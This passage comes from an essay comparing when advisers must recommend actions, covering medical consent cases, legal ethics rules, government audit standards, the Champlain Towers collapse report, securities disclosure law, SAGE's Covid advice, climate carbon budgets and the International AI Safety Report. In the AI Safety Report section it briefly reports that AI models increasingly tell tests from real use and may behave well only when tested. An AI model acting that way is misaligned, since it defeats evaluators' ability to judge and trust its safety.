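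Chief Justice Bird (1980) held in *Truman v. Thomas* that a patient who refuses a recommended test is entitled to know the material risks of refusing. If the test itself is risky, the doctor should always explain what may happen without it. If the test is safe, the doctor must explain this once the patient indicates that she will decline. Dr Thomas had argued that patients who reject expert advice should have to ask about the consequences. Bird replied that these patients know no more about medicine than patients who accept the advice.

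The court reversed the jury's verdict for Dr Thomas by four votes to three because the trial judge should have told the jury about this duty, but it did not find him liable. Justice Clark, dissenting, feared that doctors would spend most of the day explaining tests to healthy people. For safe tests, the duty is lighter than he feared because it covers only patients who refuse them, though there may be many such patients.

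By his own account, Dr Thomas recommended the right action but did not explain how much depended on it. A patient who hears only "You should have a pap smear" cannot tell whether refusing is as minor as skipping a dental check-up or as dangerous as ignoring a heart attack. Under the ruling, a recommendation is incomplete if the patient is about to reject it without understanding the risk of refusing.

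But the duty to disclose applies only when a doctor recommends something. In *Scalere v. Stenson* (1989), the California Court of Appeal held that a doctor had nothing to disclose because he had proposed no treatment after surgery. Oddly, this means a doctor may break the duty by explaining a recommended test badly, but not by never mentioning the test. A patient who was never told about the test can still sue for ordinary negligence, but has to show that a competent doctor would have recommended it.

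### Law

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 2.1 requires lawyers to use independent judgement and give candid advice. Its comments add that clients are entitled to an honest assessment, and that a lawyer should not withhold advice because the client will dislike it. The model rules have no legal force of their own, but most US states have adopted versions of them.

Lawyers generally needn't give advice until the client asks, according to the comment that the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes publishes with the state's rule on candid advice. But a lawyer may have to speak up if they know the client is planning something that will probably have "substantial adverse legal consequences" and the plan is related to the work the lawyer is doing. This duty comes from Rule 1.4, which covers keeping clients informed.

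Suppose a woman selling her business asks a lawyer to check the payment clause in the contract, and mentions that she will sign tomorrow. The lawyer finds that the payment clause is fine but notices that another clause would make her liable for the buyer's future debts. The lawyer must warn her about that clause, even though she didn't ask about it. If she had also mentioned a doubtful tax scheme unrelated to the sale, the lawyer could warn her about it but would probably have no duty to.

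If professionals wait to be asked, the clients who most need advice may not get it, because they may not know what to ask. The UK Supreme Court identified this weakness in medicine. The exception addresses it only when the client is about to do something harmful. It doesn't clearly cover a seller about to accept a safe but poor deal when a much better one is available, though a lawyer she had asked to advise on the whole deal would have to tell her about the better one.

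Under the comments, as published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, a lawyer should also recommend consulting a professional in another field when a competent lawyer would do so. The comments add that a lawyer's advice "at its best" often consists of recommending what to do when other experts disagree. A lawyer who forwards two contradictory expert reports to a client without comment therefore does less than the profession hopes for, although "at its best" describes an ideal rather than a duty.

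Clients can also give up this protection. Under the comments to the model rule, lawyers ordinarily needn't give advice that a client has said is unwanted. As with a declared abstention, both sides then know that advice has been left out, but here the client asked for the omission.

### Government audit

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, publishes *Government Auditing Standards*, usually called the Yellow Book. The current revision is from 2024. Its rules for performance audits, which examine how well a public programme works, come closest to imposing a general duty to state supported recommendations. Under these rules, auditors should, when feasible, recommend actions to correct the problems they find. The recommendations should follow logically from the findings and conclusions, address the cause of the problem, and clearly state what to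 do.

In the Yellow Book, "should" marks a requirement that auditors may depart from only in rare circumstances, and they must record their reasons when they do.

Suppose the law requires a highways agency to inspect each bridge every two years, and auditors find that it inspects only 60% of them on time because the northern and coastal districts have too few inspectors. The auditors would satisfy the standard by recommending that the agency move six inspectors to those districts by June. Recommending only that the agency "improve its inspections" would not satisfy it, because that doesn't name an action or address the cause.

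Auditors are well placed to follow such a rule because somebody else has already set the goals. In this example, the statute sets how often to inspect, so the auditors needn't decide how much a timely inspection is worth. A doctor, by contrast, can't look up how much a patient fears surgery. Taking the goals as given also limits the auditors' advice, since they can recommend how to meet a two-year deadline without considering whether four years would be more sensible.

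The words "when feasible" allow for cases where auditors may lack a good basis for recommending a remedy, such as when they can't discover why inspections are late. Auditors also report the responsible officials' views, so readers can see whether the agency disagrees and why. This makes it easier for auditors to be blunt, because a mistaken recommendation appears alongside a reply from the people who know the programme best.

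### Engineering

The US National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members, in its *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, to put public safety, health and welfare first. They must include all relevant information in their reports and tell clients when they believe a project won't succeed. If someone overrules their judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, they must notify the client or employer and any other appropriate authority.

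None of these provisions explicitly requires an engineer to recommend a remedy. But an engineer who has concluded that a bridge should close would struggle to explain why that conclusion was not relevant to her inspection report. The code also protects people who never see the report. If the engineer writes "I make no recommendation about closure", she doesn't deceive the owner, but the drivers crossing the bridge remain in the same danger. An engineer who puts public safety first therefore has less freedom to abstain than an adviser whose only duty is to the client.

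#### Champlain Towers South

Part of Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of flats in Surfside, Florida, collapsed on 24 June 2021 and killed 98 people. The engineering firm Morabito Consultants had surveyed the building in 2018. People often cite its report as a warning the owners ignored, while others say it failed to warn them. The text supports parts of both accounts.

The nine-page report of 8 October 2018, attached to an email titled *Champlain Tower Sounth* [sic] (Chouela, 2018), begins with leaking doors, cracked balcony tiles and missing hooks for window cleaners. According to page 7, the waterproofing beneath the pool deck had failed and was causing "major structural damage" to the concrete slab below. Replacing the waterproofing would be extremely expensive and disruptive, but if the owners didn't do so in the near future, the deterioration would "expand exponentially".

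Morabito recommended stripping the deck down to the structural concrete, repairing the concrete, adding a slope so that water would drain, and laying new waterproofing. The survey had found abundant cracking in the columns, beams and walls of the garage under the deck, where earlier repairs were failing. The report recommended completely replacing the slabs that showed distress and said that most of the damaged concrete needed repair "in a timely fashion".

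The Miami Herald noted within days of the disaster that the report doesn't mention a risk of collapse. It also doesn't suggest propping up the deck, keeping people off it or moving residents out. The report calls for further investigation of the balcony edges and of some rotten plywood over the entrance, but not of whether the pool deck could hold its load.

In June 2026, federal investigators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced that the collapse began at two connections between garage columns and the pool deck, which had failed in the weeks before the disaster. The slab broke around the columns, as if they had punched through it. Neighbouring connections took on the extra load and eventually failed too. When the deck broke away from the tower, it damaged two joints that supported the tower.

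Most of the weakness dated from the building's construction. In a presentation of its findings, NIST (2026) reported that in some places the original design provided less than half the strength the building code required. Builders had also placed the upper steel reinforcement too low in the slab and put too little of it over the columns. Heavy planters and a later layer of paving added weight. Corrosion, made worse by ineffective waterproofing, was most likely the final factor.

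Morabito had recommended major repairs to the part of the building that failed first, including the waterproofing. But in its report, the firm treated the danger as deterioration that would get worse and cost more to fix, and didn't identify that the deck had been too weak for almost 40 years. The firm listed the original structural drawings among the documents it reviewed, but NIST needed an independent check of the whole design to establish how weak the deck was.

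Nothing in the report suggests that the firm privately expected a collapse. If it didn't, it did not omit a supported recommendation to evacuate. It is harder to say whether its findings supported recommending a calculation of the deck's strength. "Major structural damage" to a slab above a garage seems like a good reason for one, though that is easier to think after 98 deaths. The most alarming signs also came later. A planter that had cracked and shifted by early June 2021 shows no distress in a photograph taken about 14 months before the first connection failed.

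Even without hindsight, the wording about timing is a problem, because "in a timely fashion" and "in the near future" set no date after which the owners are late. The pool deck still hadn't been replaced 32 months after the report. An engineer's duty to alert the authorities begins when someone overrules her judgement and puts lives at risk, but a client who postpones a repair with no deadline may never clearly overrule her. "Replace the deck by December 2019, or keep people off it" would have given the engineer a date on which to act.

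### Securities

People who advise on shares must disclose certain things about themselves. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the publisher of a newsletter with about 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960, the publisher bought shares, recommended them as long-term investments, and sold its own at a profit when the price rose a few days later. It didn't tell its subscribers about these trades.

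The lower courts refused to intervene because the SEC hadn't shown that the publisher meant to hurt subscribers or that subscribers had lost money. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Goldberg wrote that an investment adviser owes clients "full and fair disclosure of all material facts", and that the SEC could make the publisher reveal its trading even if the advice was honest. An adviser that trades in the shares it recommends might, perhaps without realising it, choose shares that will jump when subscribers buy them rather than shares that will do well for years.

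This disclosure duty helps clients judge an adviser's recommendation, much as knowing a stock analyst's affiliation does. It doesn't require the adviser to make any particular recommendation. In this case, a newsletter would have met the requirement by disclosing all its trading, even if it never told anyone to sell.

Companies that sell shares to the public have a different relationship with investors, and two later Supreme Court decisions govern when they can stay silent. *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) concerned a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes and told investors it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that it had taken kickbacks.

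The court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead by what it omits, because investors assume it has a reasonable basis. A company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" may be liable if it never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. The company needn't mention every doubt. Investors would not normally expect to hear that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior ones.

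*Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) dealt with a company that hadn't offered an opinion. One of Macquarie's subsidiaries stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and a new international rule was about to limit the use of such fuel in ships. Investors said SEC regulations required Macquarie to discuss this threat and that it hadn't. When the company later announced that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell about 41%.

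The investors relied on Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main US rule against securities fraud. A unanimous court held that this part covers half-truths but not pure omissions. It compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. Only the second child has said something that his silence makes misleading. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between misleading someone and merely withholding information.

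Much conduct remains lawful under these decisions. Suppose a company owns a toll bridge, and its engineers have told it that the bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing and should close.

- **The company says nothing about the bridge.** This is a pure omission, so investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b), even if another regulation required the company to speak.
- **It announces, "We believe the bridge is safe."** If the directors don't believe this, they have misstated their opinion. If they do, they may still mislead investors by hiding the engineers' contrary advice.
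- **It publishes the 10% estimate and the cost of a collapse, but not what to do about them.** Investors have the facts they need to value the shares. Unless the company has said something that implies no action is necessary, it probably hasn't told a half-truth.

Of these, publishing the estimate without a recommendation is the closest to an omitted recommendation, and securities law does little to prohibit it. The legal test is whether investors have the facts, and "The bridge should close" is a judgement about what to do. It is a fact that the engineers gave that advice, but the company usually has to disclose it only if leaving it out would make its other statements misleading. The duty is also owed to investors, who want to know what the shares are worth, so it doesn't protect drivers deciding whether to cross.

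Some omissions can still be illegal after *Macquarie*. The SEC can enforce its own disclosure requirements, and a separate law makes companies liable for omitting required facts from the documents they use to register new shares. Other statutes can require specific disclosures, as some AI disclosure laws do. But a company that has to publish its test results doesn't have to say what they imply unless a rule requires that too.

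### Does a recommendation take away the choice?

Many of these rules do not require a recommendation, and there is a reasonable argument for leaving that requirement out. A patient who hears "I recommend surgery" may stop weighing the options herself. On this view, a doctor respects the patient's autonomy by giving her the facts and letting her choose.

In an experiment reported in *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, Gurmankin and colleagues (2002) gave volunteers hypothetical medical choices in which one option was fairly obviously better for the patient's health. Some versions included a doctor's recommendation for or against that option, and others included none. The recommendations shifted volunteers' choices away from those they made without one, even towards the worse option. The researchers concluded that doctors should be careful about making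 recommendations and should take account of what the patient wants.

The experiment shows that recommendations strongly influence choices, but it is less convincing as evidence that they override people's preferences. If a doctor advises against a treatment that looks better on paper, a sensible patient may suspect that the doctor knows something the description left out, and in a real hospital that would often be true. The volunteers may have kept the same goals and changed their minds about which treatment would serve them. They also had nothing at stake and nobody to question. A real patient could ask the doctor for reasons, but might be too frightened to do so.

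The finding is more worrying when the advice reflects the doctor's own values. An obstetrician who dislikes caesareans may recommend a vaginal birth to a woman who would accept almost any operation to avoid a small risk to her baby. The woman may take this as a medical judgement, when she and the doctor actually disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

In *Physician Recommendations and Patient Autonomy*, Quill and Brody (1996) reply to the autonomy objection. They criticise what they call the independent choice model, in which doctors present the options neutrally and withhold their own views. This leaves patients to decide without the experience they came to the doctor for. Quill and Brody prefer "enhanced autonomy", in which the doctor and patient exchange views and openly discuss their differences. The doctor makes a recommendation based on the medical facts and the patient's values,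 and the patient can reject it.

Their reply seems right for a doctor who asks about the patient's goals before recommending anything. "You told me that avoiding any risk to the baby matters most, so I recommend a caesarean" gives the patient a reason she can check, and correct if the doctor has misunderstood her. It works less well in a ten-minute appointment with a stranger, where the doctor may guess the patient's values wrong. A conditional recommendation is safer there, such as "If you mainly want to protect the baby, I recommend a caesarean. If you mainly want a quick recovery, I recommend trying a vaginal birth first."

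Withholding a recommendation can also take away a choice. Dr McLellan's patient had a vaginal birth without knowing the main reason to refuse it, and she heard no argument for it that she could have disputed. Patients whose doctor openly recommends too much can at least ask for a second opinion.

The autonomy objection is also strongest where the decision depends on personal values and mainly affects the person making it, as in childbirth. It is much weaker for a bridge owner, whose choice puts other people at risk, and barely applies to an agency whose goals Congress has already set. Across these professions, the duty to recommend tends to be stronger where the objection is weaker.

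| Field | What triggers the duty | Who is owed it | What the adviser must say | Must the adviser recommend an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (UK) | Proposing treatment | The patient | Material risks and reasonable alternatives | Probably not, though a doctor with a preference should explain it |
| Medicine (California) | The patient's refusal of a recommended test, or any recommendation of a risky one | The patient | Material risks of refusing | No, but a doctor who does must explain the stakes |
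| Law (US model rules) | A request for advice, or a client's plan that will probably cause serious legal harm | The client | An honest assessment | Often, once the client asks |
| Performance audit (US government) | Findings that show a need for correction | The audited body and those who oversee it | A clear action that deals with the cause | Yes, when feasible |
| Engineering (US society's code) | Writing a report, or being overruled when lives are at risk | The client and the public | All relevant information, and a warning to the authorities if overruled | Not expressly |
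| Investment advice (US) | Advising clients | The clients | Material facts, including the adviser's own interests | No |
| Company statements (US, Rule 10b-5(b)) | Making a statement to investors | Investors | Facts that keep the statement from misleading | No |

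## Should scientists who advise governments recommend policies?

Scientists who advise governments often do not know which trade-offs the government would accept, and they need to know this to recommend a policy. An engineer can ask a bridge's owner what he wants, and a US government auditor can look up an agency's goals in a statute. But a scientist advising a minister about an epidemic may have no way to find out how many months of lost schooling the government would accept to prevent a thousand deaths, and the minister may not know either.

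Many scientists think they should report findings and leave the choice of policy to politicians. Critics reply that science and policy can't be neatly separated, and that trying to do so can lead advisers to keep quiet about what their findings imply.

### The case for abstaining

The main argument against scientists recommending policies is democratic. Voters choose ministers to weigh health against liberty and money, and can remove them if they do it badly, but voters can't remove a professor of epidemiology. If she recommends closing schools, she is judging how much children's education matters compared with older people's lives, and her training gives her no special authority on that.

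The adviser also sees only part of the problem. She may know how closing schools would affect infections, but not how it would affect exam results or nurses with children at home. She then can't compare all the consequences, so her findings support at most a conditional recommendation, such as "If bringing infections down by April matters more to you than anything else, close the schools."

Not recommending policies may also help scientists keep ministers' trust. A minister who suspects that a scientist wants a particular policy may start to doubt the scientist's findings too, much as large investors discounted ratings from analysts whose firms wanted business from the companies being rated.

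These are good reasons for advisers to state openly that they are not making a recommendation, but not for leaving a policy out of the analysis or hinting at a preference while claiming to have none.

### Values in scientific judgement

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid value judgements even when they only report findings. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. Rudner thought this should depend on how serious a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

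Suppose a minister asks whether a pesticide is safe, and let *p* be the probability that it is. Wrongly calling it safe would cause £90m of illness, and wrongly calling it dangerous would cost farmers £10m. The expected costs are:

- Call it safe: (1 − p) × £90m
- Call it dangerous: p × £10m

Calling it safe does less expected harm only if *p* is above 90%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. So two competent scientists who both estimate *p* at 80% could give the minister opposite answers because they disagree about how much illness matters.

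Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that the scientist needn't give a verdict. She can report the 80% and let the minister set the threshold. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that settling on 80% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, so the scientist must again decide whether the evidence is good enough. His point is true but less troubling, because she can give a range and the minister can see how wide it is.

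Heather Douglas makes a stronger objection to Jeffrey in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). Scientists make many small choices before they have a probability to report. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than ignoring them does. A minister can't make these choices, because there are too many and most never appear in a summary.

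Douglas doesn't think this allows scientists to conclude whatever they want. A pathologist may consider the harm of missing a cancer when she decides how to classify a doubtful slide, but she shouldn't call a slide cancerous when it clearly shows no cancer because she wants a ban.

Rudner and Douglas show that a scientist doesn't keep values out of her report by declining to recommend a policy. They don't show that she should choose the policy, since deciding how to classify a doubtful tissue slide is a much narrower judgement than deciding whether to ban a pesticide. But she should tell the minister how she decided the doubtful cases and whether deciding them the other way would have changed the result.

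### Pielke's four roles

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). The examples here apply them to the pesticide.

| Role | What the scientist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes research without considering how anyone will use it | "Here is my paper on the chemical and bees." |
| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions from the decision-maker | "Yes, it kills bees at the doses farmers use." |
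| Issue advocate | Argues for a particular policy | "Ban it." |
| Honest broker | Sets out the available policies and their likely effects | "You could ban it, restrict it to greenhouses, or pay farmers to use something else." |

Pielke thinks all four roles are legitimate. The suitable role depends on how certain the science is and whether people agree about their goals. If people learn that a tornado is coming, they all want to survive, so the forecast is almost enough for them to decide what to do. Facts about pregnancy don't settle arguments about abortion, because people who accept the same facts still disagree about what matters.

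He does object to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, where a scientist argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. "The science says we must ban this pesticide" is an example, because science can't determine how much bees are worth. A scientist can also advocate covertly by leaving things out. Suppose the minister has said that protecting bees comes first. A scientist who dislikes bans would be taking a side while appearing to be an arbiter if she reported every finding about bees but didn't mention that a ban would protect them best.

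An honest broker can't list every possible policy, so the broker has to decide which ones deserve the minister's attention, and that choice can steer the decision. Pielke thinks a committee with varied members is usually better at choosing them than one person. After hearing the options, the minister may ask the scientist which one she would choose. She can decline to answer, or she can answer as an advocate and make clear that she has changed roles.

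### SAGE and the first lockdown

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised ministers throughout the Covid-19 pandemic. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. The Government Office for Science, which supports SAGE, later told the public inquiry that SAGE's role was not to make decisions or "to tell decision-makers what they should do". Ministers also received economic, legal and ethical advice, and only they could weigh it all together. The office disliked the politicians' slogan "following the science" because it obscured the difference between the advisers' role and the ministers'.

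In practice, SAGE did advise on what to do. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), when the government published its first plan on 3 March 2020, SAGE was advising ministers to hold back restrictions until the epidemic was nearer its peak. The aim was partly to limit social and economic damage, but Whitty and Vallance also worried that people would stop complying if restrictions lasted too long. The inquiry found that this idea of "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioural science.

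Advice to wait is a recommendation, and this advice also depended on weighing infections against disruption, which was supposed to be the politicians' job. SAGE's formal position on its role is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular piece of its advice was neutral.

#### Why lockdown came late to the models

In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025), the former judge who chaired the inquiry, examined how SAGE and its subgroups worked. She found that scientists did not always understand what the government was trying to achieve. Ministers had not clearly stated their objectives or the measures they would refuse to consider. This made it harder for the scientists to give useful advice and made them conservative about which restrictions they modelled.

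John Edmunds, an epidemiologist on the modelling subgroup, told the inquiry that the group had been slow to work out what a lockdown would do. He hadn't been sure that "such radical measures were politically acceptable", so the modellers spent less time on them in early March than they should have.

Scientists can omit a policy when they choose what to study, which differs from writing a recommendation and then deleting it. If nobody has worked out what a lockdown would do, the findings may not yet support one. A minister who reads the finished analysis has no way to notice the omission. An engineer leaves a building's owner in a similar position if she never works out the cost of steel props because she assumes the owner won't pay for them.

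Edmunds was guessing what politicians would accept, which is different from what they could do, just as a bridge owner who dislikes closing roads can still close them. Ministers imposed a lockdown less than three weeks later. They might still have refused one in early March, when hospitals had few Covid patients. But if modellers leave lockdown out of their models because they assume ministers will reject it, they partly make the decision themselves instead of letting ministers see the results and decide.

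Hallett's finding puts much of the responsibility on the government, because the modellers would have needed to guess less if ministers had stated their aims. The modellers could also have asked ministers, or run the model anyway and labelled the results "We don't know whether you would consider this."

#### Evidence on the other side

Some scientists did raise stronger measures. The modelling committee warned in a report on 2 March of more than 500,000 deaths, according to Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists*. A week later, Steven Riley of Imperial College London urged the government to replace its existing approach with intense controls such as lockdown, in a paper apparently written for the same committee. Channel 4 News obtained a leaked copy of the paper and published details in *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020).

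On 10 March, Riley's colleague Neil Ferguson emailed a paper on the timing of restrictions directly to Ben Warner, an adviser in the prime minister's office. The lawyer questioning Whitty at a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) said that Ferguson was extremely keen for the prime minister to see it. Ferguson had not been confident that his views were reaching the top of government by the usual route. So the modellers could discuss lockdown among themselves, though it is less clear how much of that discussion reached ministers through official advice.

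The Government Office for Science also warned against assuming that SAGE had overlooked a measure just because ministers did not adopt it. It said that scientists had carefully considered voluntary measures in February and early March, including whether they could shrink the epidemic by bringing *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1. This is a fair correction to some of the criticism, but it doesn't contradict Edmunds, who was talking about lockdown.

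Caution about politics was one reason for the delay. Another was that Britain was testing too few people to know how far the virus had spread. On 13 March, SAGE concluded that there were several times more cases than it had thought, and modelling indicated that hospitals would be overwhelmed even with self-isolation and social distancing. A detailed model of lockdown before then might have made lockdown look less urgent than it was. Edmunds's evidence shows that guesses about politics affected the modelling, but it doesn't show how many days of delay they caused.

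The advice became much more forceful after 13 March. The government introduced voluntary measures on 16 March and closed schools, pubs and restaurants from 20 March. By the time the government announced the lockdown on 23 March, SAGE estimated that cases were doubling every three to four days and that London's intensive care units would be full within ten days.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry describes the advice behind the lockdown decision both as a forecast and as a recommendation. Hallett's published statement in *Module 2 Report* says that governments had clear and compelling advice by mid-March that the growth in infections would probably cause an unacceptable loss of life. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that they received clear and compelling advice to impose a lockdown.

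The difference between forecasting and recommending mattered little by then, because Britain's situation was close to Pielke's tornado example. No minister was willing to let hospitals collapse, so a forecast that they would collapse without a lockdown was almost a recommendation to have one. In early March, when it was less obvious what the government would sacrifice to reduce infections, a forecast alone was much less of a guide to what it should do.

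Official language also blurred the distinction between science and recommendations. When the Cabinet Office asked about tightening restrictions in London, it requested "health and behavioural science", but the government's web page for *SAGE discussion on London lockdown, 18 March 2020* (2020) describes the resulting paper as an outline of "recommendations".

Hallett accepted modelling which suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, critics of the inquiry, object that it presents a hypothetical scenario as a historical finding. They are right to question the figure's precision. Hallett herself notes that models usually assume people's behaviour stays constant unless the government intervenes,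 whereas real people changed their behaviour unpredictably. But this is no reason to think that the delay was harmless. In any case, the figure estimates how many deaths resulted from locking down a week late, which is different from the effect of modelling lockdown late.

#### One view or several?

SAGE gave its written advice through minutes that summarised the scientists' consensus. Hallett found that these left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling subgroup, argued that giving ministers a single view also gives them too few options and so pushes policy "along a particular route". This can happen even if none of the scientists recommends anything.

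Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, defended the approach. He said that if the chief advisers gave the prime minister a range of opinions, the prime minister would ask which one to listen to, and one person's view would replace a view that many experts had tested. Whitty added that he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed ministers in person, though that helped only those who attended or saw a record of the briefing.

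Hallett thought the consensus approach worked well on balance, and Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling subgroup, estimated that it delayed advice by two days at most. But Hallett wanted future minutes to record how confident the scientists were and what they were unsure about. She also wanted advisers to provide a "menu of options" and leave the choice to ministers. This is close to the role of Pielke's honest broker, and it would have given the modellers a reason to include lockdown before anyone had decided whether it was acceptable.

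Later in 2020, the official running the government's Covid taskforce began attending SAGE meetings. This gave scientists a "better understanding of what could be conceivable policy", according to evidence Hallett quotes. It probably saved them from modelling measures nobody would use. But it could encourage the habit Edmunds described, if scientists treat "conceivable" as a limit on what they study. Ministers would do better to tell scientists the government's goals than which measures it is likely to accept.

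Clear advice doesn't guarantee action. In September 2020, SAGE advised a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, but the UK government chose weaker restrictions. Northern Ireland's ministers imposed a four-week circuit breaker despite advice that six weeks were needed. Because the advice was explicit, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry could compare it with what the governments did. It is much harder to hold ministers responsible for not adopting a measure that nobody recommended.

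The UK Government (2026) "broadly agrees" with the inquiry's 19 formal recommendations. It promised to refresh its register of experts, involve a wider range of people, and publish SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable, with exceptions for sensitive information. It also says that decision-makers need a range of options. But Hallett called for a menu of options in the body of her report and listed clear objectives among the lessons of the pandemic, so neither is a formal recommendation. The government concentrated on the formal recommendations and passed other findings to its policy teams. It could improve SAGE's membership and publish all of its minutes without making ministers' objectives clear to scientists.

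### Anderson and the carbon budget

In *Duality in climate science* (2015), Kevin Anderson, a climate scientist at the University of Manchester, accused researchers of producing politically comfortable ways to limit global warming to 2°C by relying on assumptions they should have questioned more openly.

Anderson started from a carbon budget, which is the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming is likely to pass a given limit. He took his figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. For a 66% chance of staying below 2°C, people could emit no more than 1,000 billion tonnes between 2011 and 2100.

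| | Billion tonnes of CO₂ |
|---|---|
| Budget for 2011–2100 | 1,000 |
| Energy emissions, 2011–2014 | −140 |
| Future cement production | −150 |
| Future deforestation | −60 |
| Left for energy from 2015 | 650 |

Energy emissions were about 35 billion tonnes a year, so the remaining budget would last less than 19 years at that rate. Anderson concluded that staying within the budget would require profound and immediate changes in how people produce and use energy.

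Most published scenarios looked much gentler. Anderson examined 400 scenarios from the IPCC's database that gave at least a 50% chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Of these, 344 assumed that people would later remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, using technologies that nobody had shown would work at that scale. In the other 56, global emissions peaked around 2010, which had not happened. Anderson accused modellers of censoring their own research to fit the prevailing political and economic outlook.

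The modellers could reply that they disclosed the assumption. The IPCC's 2014 summary for policymakers stated that scenarios of this kind typically depended on removing carbon dioxide, and that it was uncertain whether the methods would be available at the necessary scale. But a minister who heard only that 2°C was still achievable would not have known this.

Another reply is that a scenario is not a recommendation. In *Mapmakers and navigators, facts and values* (2014), Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's work on reducing emissions, and Jan Minx argued that scientists should act as mapmakers, charting the possible routes and leaving policymakers to choose among them. This is a reasonable division of labour if the map shows the routes that people would rather not take. Anderson complained partly that such routes were missing, because few modellers explored how much wealthy people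 could quickly cut their energy use.

Scientists also disagreed about the technology. In 2016, Anderson and Glen Peters called reliance on carbon removal an unjust and high-stakes gamble. Klaus Lackner and colleagues replied in *The promise of negative emissions* (2016) that this position would sideline options the world might need. Modelers who expect carbon removal to work are not censoring themselves when they include it.

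Anderson's charge is harder to prove than the problem in SAGE's modelling. Edmunds was describing his own reasons, whereas Anderson's count of scenarios shows that researchers made similar assumptions, but not why. They may have feared politicians' reactions, believed in the technology, or used models that pick the cheapest route on paper.

In 2021, the IPCC estimated that people could emit another 1,150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and have a 67% chance of staying below 2°C. That budget is larger than the one Anderson used, so his timetable was too tight by this later estimate. The change doesn't affect his argument that scientists should state uncomfortable assumptions prominently.

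### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and states that it makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report's chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop the methods behind modern AI.

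The democratic argument for abstaining is unusually strong here because the report's readers include dozens of governments, which disagree about how to weigh economic growth, military strength and safety. A recommendation that follows from one government's goals may not follow from another's. Governments might also have refused to take part if they had expected the report to include recommendations on how to regulate AI companies.

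Readers can still draw conditional recommendations from the report. For example, it found that it had become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use, so a model might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. A government that wants to be confident a model is safe before its release therefore shouldn't rely only on tests the model can recognise. The report could include this recommendation without specifying how much risk a government should accept.

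They also describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. This is Rudner's problem on a larger scale, since how much evidence to wait for depends on which mistake would be worse, and the writers leave that choice to governments.

Bengio gives his own views elsewhere. In October 2025, he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A year later, he urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. Readers can therefore find out what Bengio would do without having to infer it from the report.

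A drawback of this arrangement is that a government that dislikes Bengio's opinions may suspect they influenced his summary of the evidence. But keeping his opinions private wouldn't remove any such influence, and would make it harder for readers to check for it. The large number of contributors also gives some protection, because a chair with strong views has to produce a text that people who don't share them will accept.

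A minister who reads only the report could make the opposite mistake and assume that experts recommend nothing because they see no need for urgent action. The declaration at the start should prevent this if the minister notices it. Bengio's public statements also help, but one person's statements carry less authority than a report by a large international group.

### Does advocacy damage scientists' credibility?

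Scientists often say they avoid recommending policies because people would stop trusting them. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed each of 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him, chosen at random. In the mildest, he described recent evidence about the climate. In others, he discussed the risks or possible solutions, or urged people to act. In the two strongest, he called for a specific policy, either limits on carbon dioxide from power plants or more nuclear power stations.

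The scientist's credibility was similarly high in five of the six versions and lower in the sixth, in which he called for more nuclear power. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the groups.

So recommending a policy didn't necessarily damage the scientist's credibility, but the choice of policy mattered. People may have objected to nuclear power itself, or been surprised that a climate scientist supported it. The experiment didn't test how people would react to seeing him campaign for years, and someone reading one Facebook post has little reason to worry about whether his advice to a government is impartial.

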